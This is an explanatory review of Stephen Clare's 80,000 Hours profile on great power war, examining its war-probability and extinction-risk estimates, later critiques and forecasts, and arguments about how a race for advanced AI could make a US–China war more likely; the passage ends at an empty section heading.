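# Stephen Clare's 80,000 Hours profile on great power war

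## What the profile is and what it argues

*Great power conflict*, by the researcher Stephen Clare, is a long article on the risk of war between the world's most powerful countries. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, first published it in mid-2023. The nonprofit grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out which uses of time and money help others most. The article is one of its "problem profiles", each of which assesses a global problem as something a reader might spend a career on. Clare puts the chance of a great power war before 2050 at about one in three, and argues that such a war could, at the extreme, ruin humanity's long-term prospects.

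80,000 Hours compares problems using three tests. Scale is how big the problem is. Neglectedness is how few people already work on it, which matters because a newcomer to a crowded field will struggle to find important work that others have missed. Solvability is how much extra work would help. War rates very highly on scale, but much lower on neglectedness and solvability.

Clare's estimate of neglectedness shows how rough these judgements are. He assumes that the US government employs 250,000 people on work broadly related to great power war and that 5% of their effort goes to the issues that concern him, which is equivalent to 12,500 people. Applying the same share to an assumed 10,000 researchers in think tanks and universities adds another 500. The total is about 13,000, and Clare thinks that counting other countries could double or triple it. He compares this with an earlier 80,000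 Hours estimate that about 400 people worked on existential risks from advanced AI. His inputs are guesses, but even if the total were ten times too high, it would still exceed the AI estimate. The summary gives no number for solvability. Clare calls the task very difficult, partly because scholars of international relations still disagree about basic questions such as when deterrence works.

### Clare and the origins of the text

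Clare has a master's degree in natural resource sciences from McGill University and a bachelor's degree in arts and science from McMaster University, according to GovAI's *Stephen Clare*. He did not train in international relations, and began studying war at Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropic donors, by working through book-length literature reviews and interviewing about 20 experts. EA Forum's *Stephen Clare*, a short autobiography, also lists an earlier job as an analyst at the United Nations Development Programme and a later fellowship at the Forethought Foundation. There he worked with the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, on *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's book on what people today owe later generations.

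He has since moved into AI governance, first at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and then at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where he oversaw research programmes. He was one of two lead writers of the second International AI Safety Report (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026. In November 2026 GovAI's *Team* page still listed him as an affiliate and as lead writer of the report's "next edition". That wording is at least a year old, so it may refer to the edition already published.

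The profile builds directly on Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report*, which Clare wrote for donors in 2021. In that report he considered three models: one that used the historical rate of about two major wars per century, one that drew the size of each war from a distribution with a very long tail, and one that assumed war had become much less likely after 1945. He gave each a subjective weight and estimated a one-in-three chance of a war at least on the scale of World War II in the next 100 years. The profile gives the same figure, but for a period of less than three decades and a war that could be much smaller.

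Three posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, followed in 2022. In one, Clare traced how rivalry could lead to catastrophe, and in another he estimated the likelihood of a third world war. In the last, *How bad could a war get?*, published in November, Clare and Martin (2022) used a statistical model from the political scientist Bear Braumoeller to calculate the chance that any given war grows to eight billion battle deaths. The profile combines this work and adds career advice.

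80,000 Hours introduced the profile with a short companion article by Clare, *What the war in Ukraine shows us about catastrophic risks*, which used the invasion as an example of how wars can escalate. Many people had expected Russian troops to take Kyiv in weeks. By the war's 17th month, US officials estimated that about 70,000 soldiers had died, more than died in 80% of the wars of the past two centuries. Clare (2023) reads the profile aloud in *Great power conflict (Article)*, a recording of an hour and 19 minutes released on 22 September 2023.

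### Great powers and great power war

Scholars don't agree on which countries are great powers. They often define the term by military strength, which depends heavily on the size of a country's economy. Clare defines a great power as a country whose foreign policy strongly affects geopolitical outcomes that could matter for a very long time. He counts the United States, China, Russia and India. Russia's economy is only about a fifth the size of America's, but it qualifies because it has the world's largest nuclear arsenal and has shown that it will use force abroad. Clare admits that one could also argue for Japan, Brazil, Pakistan or several European states, and says he left them out for practical reasons.

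Clare's one-in-three forecast is for a conflict with at least one of the four countries on each side and at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. That threshold is low enough that a border war between China and India in the Himalayas could meet it, even if the fighting didn't spread. Clare says in a note that a third world war, or the widespread use of nuclear weapons, is much less likely. But elsewhere in the profile he describes a modern great power war as an "all-out conflict", and a reader who misses the note could easily think the one-in-three figure refers to that.

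### From rivalry to long-term harm

Clare sees three ways in which rivalry between great powers could damage the long-term future. One is by raising international tension, even without a war. He follows the political scientist Barry O'Neill in defining tension as a shared worry about an imminent conflict. He imagines a thermometer for it, which would have read low in the years after the Soviet Union fell and high for much of the Cold War, when the two superpowers made the world much more dangerous without fighting each other directly. Nuclear warheads increased from 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but went on developing bioweapons for decades, and agents escaped from its laboratories and killed dozens of people. False alarms and military accidents happened regularly, and leaders who already feared an attack were more likely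 to mistake them for one.

For this reason Clare calls tension an existential risk factor, meaning something that raises the chance of human extinction, or of permanent and severe damage to humanity's prospects, but need not cause either by itself. Tension also hinders cooperation. In 2022 China broke off climate talks with the United States in protest over Taiwan, and Russian delegates reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention after Russia invaded Ukraine.

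In 2022 Clare was less sure whether international tension raises or lowers the total risk, and he left it out of his numerical model for that reason. He pointed out that frightened countries also build defences, and that a divided world tries a wider range of policies, so governments are less likely to all make the same mistake. In the profile he writes more flatly that lowering tension would lower the total risk. The Cold War examples are good evidence that rivalry produces dangerous weapons and moments, but weaker evidence about its net effect, because nobody has listed what the same rivalry prevented.

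The next route is war itself. Great powers could use nuclear, biological or autonomous weapons on an unprecedented scale, which could kill everyone or bring down civilisation for good. Clare is worried partly about speed. Genghis Khan's conquests killed about a tenth of the world's population over some two decades, but Clare thinks a modern war could kill the same share in hours, leaving little time to negotiate. He thinks survivors of a collapse might well rebuild, but they would be exposed to other disasters in the meantime.

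A smaller war could still have lasting effects by changing who runs the world and by what rules. Clare's main example is World War II. Fascists controlled several of the most powerful countries before the war. It was followed by a wave of democratisation, the creation of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. A different victor would have built different institutions, and an authoritarian victor today might use digital surveillance to entrench its power worldwide. Clare calls such a shift a trajectory change, meaning a lasting change in how good or bad the long-term future is. He concedes that the World War II example points towards a better world, so he rests his case mainly on effects he considers clearly harmful, such as mass death and dangerous weapons.

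Of these routes, Clare's headline estimate covers only the direct effects of a war, which he gives a 0.05% to 2% chance of seriously damaging the long-term future this century. Yet in his earlier Founders Pledge report, he had concluded that most of the risk came from failures of cooperation and from emerging technologies, including advanced AI. Several of those dangers could arise without a war. If he was right, the headline estimate leaves out much of the danger from great power rivalry.

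### How a war could start

On 27 October 1962, near the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States sent a U-2 spy plane towards the Arctic to gather data on Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights hid the stars, and the pilot made a navigation error and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet commanders sent fighters to intercept the plane. American radar operators saw them, and nuclear-armed F-102 fighters took off to protect the U-2. The pilot noticed his mistake and turned back before the two groups of fighters met. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy asking whether the flight was "a provocation".

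Clare opens the 80,000 Hours profile with this story, which he takes from O'Neill, to show how a war could begin by accident if one side mistakes an event for an attack and responds. He also describes a case from 1904, when a Russian warship mistook a British fishing fleet for Japanese torpedo boats, sank one boat and killed two people. For a time, war between Britain and Russia seemed imminent. He thinks a faulty computer or satellite is now a more likely trigger than a lost pilot, although such malfunctions have become rarer as monitoring systems have improved. Neither incident led to war, so they show that accidents which could start a war do happen, but not how often one would.

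Most wars have been started deliberately, and Clare expects that the next one between great powers would be too. It is puzzling that anyone would choose war. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each, are equally likely to win a war over it, and would each lose 20 by fighting. Each can expect 30 on average from war (half of 100, minus 20), so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each more than 30. To explain why countries sometimes fail to agree on such a division, Clare uses five reasons from the economist Chris Blattman's book *Why We Fight* (2022).

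Two of Blattman's explanations for war concern what leaders want. Unchecked interests arise when a ruler stands to gain from a war while citizens and soldiers bear the costs. Clare's example is Vladimir Putin, who leads a highly centralised government. Intangible incentives are rewards such as honour, revenge or status, which can make a war seem worth its costs. Both China and the United States have such incentives over Taiwan. China sees its territorial integrity and the righting of past injustices at stake, while the United States sees its democratic ideals and its reputation for defending allies at stake.

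Two more concern what leaders know. The first is uncertainty. States hide their strength or bluff to win concessions, and a rival's best response may be to call the bluff. Early in the Cold War, for instance, American analysts wrongly believed that the Soviet nuclear arsenal was larger than their own. This led to an arms race, but the same ignorance can lead to a fight. The second is misperception, where leaders misjudge a rival's strength, beliefs or resolve. A leader who expects to take a capital in weeks, as many observers expected of Russia in 2022, will demand terms that the other side refuses.

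Clare places the remaining cause, the commitment problem, at the core of relations between the United States and China. A bargain reflects the relative strength of the parties when they make it. If one of them is growing faster, it will later be able to insist on better terms, and it cannot credibly promise today that it will not. The other side can foresee this and may prefer to fight while its chances are still good, even though both would gain from a deal that somebody could enforce. China's economy has been growing faster than America's, so an arrangement that looks fair to both governments now may look lopsided to Beijing in 20 years.

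Blattman's list helps explain why states might deliberately go to war, but it doesn't show that they probably will. Rivals live with several of these conditions for decades and stay at peace. Clare repeats Blattman's reminder that most potential wars never happen in the 80,000 Hours companion article.

### What has changed since 2023

80,000 Hours has revised the profile since it first came out, and the clearest difference concerns AI. In the summary he posted in July 2023, Clare named military AI systems as something to make safer and wrote that the field badly needed people who understood both geopolitics and the risks of advanced AI, but he did not present AI as a reason to expect war. The current summary adds three claims that do, or come close to it: rapidly advancing AI may change how wars are fought and cause dangerous geopolitical upheaval; it could shift the global balance of power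 in ways that raise the risk of war; and it may enlarge economies, arsenals and military budgets while making wars faster and bigger. In the 2021 report, the worry was mainly the reverse, that tension between states could lead to more dangerous technology.

The additions were in place by December 2025, when 80,000 Hours had the text online under the title *Great power war*. The body of the profile also has a section on how a race for AI could lead to conflict. One of the section's notes calls Joe Biden a former president, so 80,000 Hours must have revised at least that note after January 2025. It is unclear how much of the section dates from 2023.

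The revision was uneven. In the current text, one passage gives an estimate of one million people killed or wounded in Ukraine, but a later one gives "hundreds of thousands of casualties". The forecasts from the prediction platform Metaculus still date from March and June 2023. The argument now covers how AI could add to the danger, but the two headline estimates, one in three and 0.05% to 2%, haven't changed since July 2023, except that the word "directly" now limits the second to damage from war itself.

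## The probability estimates and how they were made

### The chance of war this century

Clare starts from the same historical rate as in his Founders Pledge report, about two major wars a century, or a 2% chance each year. The rate covers the past 500 years and counts only general wars, which involved most of the great powers of their day. If the risk stayed at that level, the chance of avoiding such a war from 2023 to 2100 would be 0.98^77, or 21%, so the chance of at least one would be 79%.

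But there has been no general war since 1945, and Clare (2022) weighed two explanations for that in *How likely is World War III?*. Under "constant risk", the danger never changed and the world was lucky. The chance of going 77 years without such a war (1945 to 2022) was then 21%, which is low but not astonishing. Under "durable peace", something about the world changed after 1945. Clare assumed that the annual risk fell by 80%, to 0.4%, which raises the chance to 73%.

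Clare finds evidence both that the risk of great power war has fallen and that it has stayed constant. Nuclear weapons have made such a war more destructive, and trade has made peace more profitable. But Clare cites an estimate that the growth of US–China trade cut the chance of conflict between the two by 27%, which is too little to explain the whole peace, and world trade was also at a record high just before World War I. Democracy can't explain why the Cold War never became a direct war between the superpowers, since the Soviet Union wasn't a democracy. In favour of constant risk, there is still no world government to enforce agreements, leaders still make mistakes, and the Cold War had several close calls.

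Clare combined the two hypotheses using Bayes' rule, a formula for how far evidence should shift a belief. Setting the long peace aside, he gave constant risk a weight of 65% and durable peace 35%. Multiplying each weight by the chance of 77 peaceful years under that hypothesis gives 0.137 for constant risk and 0.257 for durable peace. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the new weights are 35% and 65%. Constant risk implies a 79% chance of war by 2100 and durable peace implies 27%, so the weighted average is 45%.

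Clare also tried other starting weights. With 80% on constant risk, the forecast rises to 55%, and with 40% it falls to 35%. The forecast depends more on the assumed 80% drop in risk. The same method gives 65% if durable peace means the risk only halved, and 29% if it means the risk fell by 95%. Clare acknowledged a problem with the starting weights. He tried to judge the arguments for durable peace as if he didn't know how long the peace had lasted, but scholars developed many of those arguments to explain that peace, so he may have counted some of the evidence twice.

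### Whether war has declined

The main case for constant risk comes from Bear Braumoeller's book *Only the Dead* (2019), which tests whether war has become rarer or smaller since 1816. According to a favourable scholarly review from ISSF, a forum on international security, his central finding is that the data don't support any overall rise or fall in how often states go to war, although some regions, such as Western Europe, have become more peaceful. The Mershon Center at Ohio State University reports his argument that earlier periods were also fairly peaceful, and that a trend line alone can't distinguish a real change from ordinary variation.

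The computer scientist Aaron Clauset reached a similar result in a 2018 study in *Science Advances*. He compared wars before and after World War II and told Nautilus that he found no evidence of a change in their sizes or in how often they start. He still called himself an optimist and thought other evidence pointed to a falling risk of large wars among some nations.

Very large wars are so rare that such tests could easily miss a real decline, so failing to detect a change is weak evidence that nothing changed. A review of Braumoeller's book hosted by the Peace Research Institute Oslo found him "rather convincing" on how often conflicts start, but called his case for an unchanging distribution of war sizes "weak and confused". He had fitted a curve to the wars from each of two periods and failed to reject the hypothesis that the curves had the same slope.

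The data also have gaps. Braumoeller used the Correlates of War, a dataset widely used by scholars of conflict. A commenter on Clare's 2022 post pointed out that, before 1920, the dataset counts a country as a state only if it had more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions with both Britain and France. It therefore begins in 1816 with 23 states, all in Europe except the United States and Turkey. A dataset with looser rules has 135. Europe was also unusually calm just after the Napoleonic Wars, so Braumoeller was in effect comparing a peaceful part of the world in the 19th century with the whole world in the 20th. The commenter expected that global data would show a long-run decline.

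An academic dispute concerned a similar problem. Harrison and Wolf claimed that the frequency of conflicts between pairs of states had risen steadily over 130 years. Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Steve Pickering replied that the trend was probably an artefact of the data, which also came from the Correlates of War project. Harrison and Wolf accepted some of the criticism and agreed that they should have given more thought to other datasets and to what counts as a war.

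These objections weaken the case for starting with as much as 65% on constant risk. A reader who finds them persuasive might start with 40% instead, which gives a forecast nearer 35%. The objections don't affect Clare's figure of two general wars a century, which comes from historical studies covering 500 years.

### From 45% by 2100 to one in three by 2050

Projecting both hypotheses from 2023 to 2050 gives a weighted chance of war of about 21%; the 80,000 Hours profile gives 22%. Its headline estimate is higher, at one in three ("about 30%" in a note), and Clare offers no calculation that explains the difference. He says that forecasts, statistical models and his reading of current tensions all informed the headline estimate, so it is partly a judgement. Elsewhere he calls anything from 10% to 50% reasonable for the coming decades.

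Part of the gap may come from a change in what Clare counts. The political scientist Jack Levy, one source of the historical rate, defined a general war as one involving at least two-thirds of the great powers and more than 1,000 battle deaths per million people. Clare's forecast uses a far lower threshold of 1,000 battle deaths in a year. Smaller wars are more common, so the forecast should be higher than the base rate suggests.

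It is hard to say how much higher. Chinese and American soldiers fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and China and India fought a border war in 1962. Both would count as great power wars if the profile's list of four great powers applied in those years. The 77-year peace that moved Clare towards the durable peace hypothesis would then be only an absence of general war, and weaker evidence about the smaller wars that his headline estimate includes.

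Clare uses a historical rate of two general wars a century. Seven studies that Levy reviewed average 1.5, but Clare says the difference is unimportant. He is right, because using 1.5 lowers his estimated probability of war by 2100 only from 45% to about 41%.

### What other forecasters think

Clare compared his numbers with those on Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts and gives more weight to people with good records. The table shows the 2023 values in the profile beside later ones from *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?*, which TomL posted in 2021, *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?*, which Stevens posted in 2021, Metaculus' *Will there be a China-India war by 2035?* (2021) and Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*

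| War | In the profile, 2023 | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| US–China before 2035 | 17% | 15% (November 2025) |
| US–Russia before 2050 | 20% | 10% (October 2025) |
| China–India before 2035 | 19% | 12% (August 2025) |
| World War III before 2050 | 20% | 22% (September 2026) |

Small changes in these estimates mean little. In December 2024 Metaculus users put the chance of a US–China war at 9%, well below their forecasts before and after. They put the chance of World War III at 25% in June 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) reports that the same forecast rose from 20% to 22% between March and April 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, so the June 2026 figure is only three percentage points higher than the one from April 2022.

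The three questions about pairs of countries are the best check on Clare's headline estimate because they use his threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. Metaculus' *China-India War by 2035*, for example, requires that many in a single calendar year. If the three wars were independent, the 2023 values would imply a 46% chance of at least one, and the later values a 33% chance. These totals are too high because the wars aren't independent: one could set off another, or the same crisis could cause both. But two of the questions stop in 2035, which makes the totals too low as a forecast for 2050. Allowing for both problems, his estimate of one in three looks reasonable, and it fits the later forecasts better than the ones he had.

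The World War III question fits Clare's estimates less well. It covers only wars that kill more than 10 million people and involve countries with over 30% of the world's economy or over half its people. Clare writes that his 22% is "aligned" with the Metaculus forecasts, but he also thinks World War III is much less likely than the war in his 30% forecast. If the chance of any great power war is 30% and the chance of World War III is 20%, then about two in three great power wars would have to become world wars. Either the Metaculus users are too pessimistic about escalation, or Clare's headline estimate is too low for the much broader event it covers.

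Clare found few expert forecasts. In one survey of 50 experts, the median estimates of the chance of war over the next 20 years were 10% for the US and China, 12.5% for China and India, and 20% for NATO and Russia. He put little weight on the results because the organisers hadn't named the experts or specified exactly what would count as a war.

Five members of Samotsvety, a group of accomplished forecasters, discussed the 2022 post and put the chance of a great power war this century at 23.5%, about half of Clare's 45%. If that risk is spread evenly over the years, the chance by 2050 is about 9%. They cited how nuclear weapons have changed leaders' incentives and the likelihood of particular wars, such as one over Taiwan. But they put the chance of a war at least as bad as World War II at 25%, while Clare had put it at about 10%. They weren't sure whether that question covered only wars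 between great powers. If it did, their two answers contradict each other, because a great power war that destructive can't be more likely than a great power war of any size. The profile still uses Clare's 45%.

### The risk to the long-term future

Clare's range of 0.05% to 2% requires a different kind of estimate, of how likely a war is to grow until it kills everyone or does lasting damage. Most wars stay small. The Correlates of War lists 95 wars between states, with a median of 8,000 battle deaths. The mean is 334,000 because a few wars were enormous, including World War II, which had almost 17 million.

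Braumoeller described this pattern with a power law, a distribution in which very large events are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. In his version, each tenfold increase in battle deaths makes a war only about three times less likely. He estimated that any given war has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming at least twice as deadly as World War II. Extinction would take eight billion deaths, more than 250 times that toll, but the chance falls only to about 1 in 3,300. If a war begins every two years, the average since 1816, there would be 50 in the next century, with about a 1.5% chance that one of them causes extinction.

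Clare thinks that this figure is, on balance, too high. An extinction-level war would be more than 100 times the size of World War II, far beyond anything in the data. The logistics would be immensely complicated, and almost any leader would want to stop before everyone was dead. There are also reasons to think the figure is too low. The data include wars fought with cannons and horses, and they leave out civilian deaths. If one civilian died for every soldier, just over four billion battle deaths would be enough for extinction.

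His other method adds up the dangers of different weapons. 80,000 Hours had estimated the direct risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear weapons at about 0.01% over 100 years. Clare guesses that half of this, 0.005%, would come through a major conflict. He then assumes the same 0.005% for each of four other routes: biological weapons, AI, weapons that nobody can yet predict, and conventional war. The five routes add up to 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000.

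Only the nuclear share is based on an earlier estimate, and even there the half is a guess. The equal shares are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the profile. Clare finds it difficult to imagine a conventional war killing everyone, but he describes AI systems that could direct large numbers of autonomous weapons, escalate a war beyond human control and speed up the invention of other weapons. It would be surprising if the two were equally dangerous. If AI's share were ten times larger, the total would rise to 0.07%, and if it were 100 times larger, to 0.52%. Clare gives no evidence that would rule out either. The conventional share of 0.005% is 300 times smaller than the figure from Braumoeller's model, which Clare thought too high but hard to dismiss.

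He uses these two methods to estimate the chance of an extinction-level war at 0.025% to 1%. The lower end is the sum of the five shares, and the upper end is a rounded judgement somewhat below Braumoeller's 1.5%.

Clare then doubles both ends of the range to allow for trajectory change. A war that killed 800 million people would be about three times as likely as one that killed eight billion, but its long-term effects would be much less certain, so he treats the two risks as roughly equal. The doubling is also a guess, and it may count some harm twice, because the nuclear estimate already covered existential catastrophe, not only extinction.

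### The dispute over the largest wars

In the 2022 post Clare had put the chance of an extinction-level war by 2100 at about 1%, using Braumoeller's power law and the two hypotheses about the frequency of war. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours objected that a war would be unlikely to continue once 90% of people were dead. Clare replied later that year that logistics or public pressure might limit the size of wars, but that weapons technology no longer did. The Samotsvety forecasters gave 0.1%, because they also doubted that the power law would hold at such extremes.

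Vasco Grilo published the most detailed criticism in December 2023, after the profile appeared, but it addressed the 2022 post. He calculated the number of soldiers who died in war each year from 1816 to 2014 as a share of the world's population, then fitted 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of those years. Many fitted about as well as a power law, but their tails fell much faster. The median extinction risk across the 100 best fits was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year, or once in 16 trillion years.

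Clare's 1% works out at about 0.0124% a year. Grilo got 0.0122% when he used only a power law, so their data imply nearly the same risk. They disagree about the shape of the tail and how to combine the candidate distributions. If Grilo had taken the mean of his 100 distributions instead of the median, he would have got 0.132% a year, about ten times Clare's figure. He preferred the median because a few extreme models dominate a mean. But if only one of the models can be right and nobody knows which, the chance that it is one that implies a high risk should count, and the median largely leaves that out. A simple mean isn't satisfactory either, since it weights every curve in a software library equally, whether or not there is any reason to think that wars follow it. There are so few large wars to learn from that the choice of method can change the result by ten orders of magnitude.

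Clare agreed that his earlier estimates were too high and that he should have allowed for other distributions, but he thought Grilo had overcorrected. About a third of the wars in the data were fought before 1900, when nobody could have fought across four continents, and he argued that technology had since changed how large a war could become. He also objected that anyone who began with such a low probability would need an implausible amount of evidence to become worried, even in a world with 12,000 nuclear warheads. Grilo replied that his figure was a starting point drawn from history, not his final view, and that it could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. He added that the area nuclear powers could destroy in a first strike had fallen by 89% since 1962.

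Clare and Grilo came closest to agreeing when Grilo split the problem into steps. In Grilo's models, a risk as high as Clare's estimate would require a war that killed a tenth of humanity in a year to have about a 15% chance of going on to kill everyone. Clare found this framing compelling and said it might mean his estimate was about ten times too high. A tenth of his estimate would be roughly 0.1% this century, which matches the Samotsvety forecast and is well within the profile's range for extinction. The 1% at the top of that range would then be hard to defend, but 80,000 Hours has not changed it.

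## How AI could make war between the United States and China more likely

### The danger without AI

Clare considers the United States and China the most worrying pair of great powers, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. He starts with the commitment problem that China's faster growth creates. He notes that the political scientist Graham Allison found that 12 of 16 historical shifts of power between states ended in war. Most other analyses find a smaller effect, and the result depends on what counts as a shift.

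Whether China has already caught up also depends on the measure. Clare thinks its economy is probably still smaller than America's at market exchange rates, but larger after adjusting for local prices. The United States spent far more on its military in 2021, $801 billion against China's $293 billion. Clare relies on a Goldman Sachs forecast from December 2022 that China's economy will overtake America's by about 2040. The forecast predates the boom in AI investment, so it is of little use for judging how AI might change either country's growth.

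Taiwan is the dispute most likely to turn this rivalry into a war. In June 2023, Metaculus users put the chance that a conflict between China and Taiwan would cause at least 100 deaths by 2050 at 68%, compared with 17% for a US–China war before 2035. The forecasts cover different periods, but part of the gap presumably reflects the chance that the United States would stay out or that the fighting would stop early.

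The two governments have not come closer on Taiwan since. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Xi warned of a possible conflict if the two countries mishandled the issue, according to Commersant's *China to buy $17 bil in US farm products per year*. The White House fact sheet on the summit did not mention Taiwan. Both sides claimed to have achieved stability, but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and found that they meant different things by it.

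### The argument about AI

Clare applies the same reasoning to AI, which could shift power much faster. AI that could do most jobs might make an economy grow at an unprecedented rate. It might also provide new weapons, better intelligence and automated forces, and help a country win allies by sharing the benefits. A rival would see these gains coming, and the leading country couldn't credibly promise not to exploit them. The rival might therefore attack while it still had a chance, or neglect safety in a race to catch up. Clare describes the advantages and the rival's fear when he discusses AI, but the point about promises comes from his general discussion of commitment problems.

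AI could also change which country has more to fear from waiting. If China's economy grows faster, China will gain power relative to the United States. But American companies have better AI chips, and if that lead grows, the United States may gain power instead. Each government could then believe that the other will be stronger later, which would give both a reason to act early.

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon traced wars between rational states mainly to uncertainty and the commitment problem, which are both on Blattman's list. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both explanations to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, and puts more weight on the commitment problem.

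An invented example illustrates that problem. States A and B divide 10 units a year for 11 years, and the winner of a war takes everything that is left. A has a 50% chance of winning a war now but only a 20% chance from the second year, because B will gain a large advantage. War costs each side 10 units. If A fights now, it can expect 45 (half of 110, minus 10). If it waits, it can get at most 10 in the first year. After that, B could expect 70 from a war (80% of the remaining 100, minus 10), so B will never leave A more than 30. Waiting is therefore worth at most 40 to A, so A attacks. B would be better off promising A a total of 46 to avoid the war, but A knows that B would have no reason to keep the promise once it had the advantage.

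If each side loses 20 by fighting, war now is worth only 35 to A, while waiting could bring it as much as 50. A can then wait if it expects tolerable terms later. If the loss from fighting is more than 55, it exceeds what A could hope to gain, and A would wait even if B later took everything.

Nuclear weapons weaken Clare's argument because a nuclear war would harm the United States and China far more than losing almost anything they might bargain over. The exception is a government that expects a rival's AI to threaten its survival, because waiting could then be as bad for it as war. The argument therefore requires at least one government to believe that the AI advantage would be close to total, not just large.

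### Whether an AI lead would be decisive

Researchers call such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines it as the ability to get one's way by every means of power and to keep that position indefinitely.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of "mere months could be decisive" because AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time. Others worry that such AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence that stops every missile. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think AI may already be starting to speed up its own development, since AI coding agents now play a crucial part in building AI.

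Faster software doesn't by itself disarm a nuclear power, though. The leading country would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to a level it could accept, and Patell and Guest point out that many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. A defence that stopped 99 of every 100 warheads would still let five through in an attack with 500. Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them. New ideas also have to go through procurement and production, and spies may steal them during that time.

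These objections make a decisive lead within months look unlikely, but they concern technology that nobody has built. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), experts consider whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental tasks, would change the nuclear balance at all or mainly put destructive power in more hands.

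The risk of war may depend more on what leaders believe than on what is possible. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. The newsletter Import AI suggests that if belief in powerful AI makes preventive attacks more likely, people who explain its importance to governments may add to the danger.

### Seeing a lead in time and stopping it

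A preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from growing stronger, makes sense only if the attacker knows when to act. Analysts can't measure AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and Rendall and colleagues describe current tests as imprecise and often wrong. This uncertainty makes a preventive attack harder to time. It also means two governments could both expect to win the same war, especially if one had secretly hacked the other's systems.

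Rendall and colleagues suggest that policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. It is no longer safe to assume they will dismiss it. Trump's administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chinese planners have to allow for the possibility that he expects AI to disarm China, although the slogan doesn't show that he does.

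In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals would answer a bid for AI dominance with sabotage. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* describes possible attacks, from hacking data centres to physical strikes on computing and power facilities. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of such attacks would keep the peace, but Clare thinks an actual attack could lead to war.

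That hope depends on sabotage working and the victim tolerating it. Rendall and colleagues have doubts about both. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a large AI programme, and they find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving at explosive speed.

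Specialists disagree about the proposal. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend it, arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects a world of threatened attacks and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, also favour resilience. They want the United States to prepare for rapidly changing AI-enabled forces, whatever the pace of the race.

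RAND's most direct study of the question is more reassuring than Clare's profile. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms. They gave no number for this political judgement, so readers can't use it to estimate how much AI should add to Clare's one-in-three forecast.

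Burdette and Demelash also think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. If they are right, the danger could be greatest after a breakthrough, when the leading country sees its rival about to catch up. Clare describes only the fears of the country that is behind.

### Whether the leader could promise restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States, if it did get far ahead, could convince other countries that it wouldn't use its AI to threaten their survival.

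The usual method is a public pledge, which works because breaking it hurts the government that made it. Here the harm would probably be too small. American voters might forgive a broken promise to an adversary if it made their country dominant, and other states might no longer be strong enough to punish the United States. An aggressive government could make the pledge, wait until it had the advantage, and then break it. Even a sincere pledge might not last, since new officials could take over or power could change what the current ones want.

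More robust commitments, which Patell and Guest call "foreclosure guarantees", would make it very hard or impossible for the United States to threaten another state's survival. They also discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave, and using hardware to keep models from having certain capabilities. Some of their most promising ideas depend on technology that doesn't yet exist.

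But a rival may not need complete reassurance. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy another state. If a Chinese planner gave each of these a 30% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, the chance of all three would be about 3%. If a promise the planner only partly believed halved the last of these chances, it would also halve the total. Patell and Guest add that a rival might expect to catch up eventually, in which case a promise would need to last only until then.

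This is a weakness in Clare's argument. He is right that nobody can fully guarantee restraint, but states have lived with imperfect guarantees before. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability when it could have tried harder to gain the ability to win a nuclear war.

### Racing without a war

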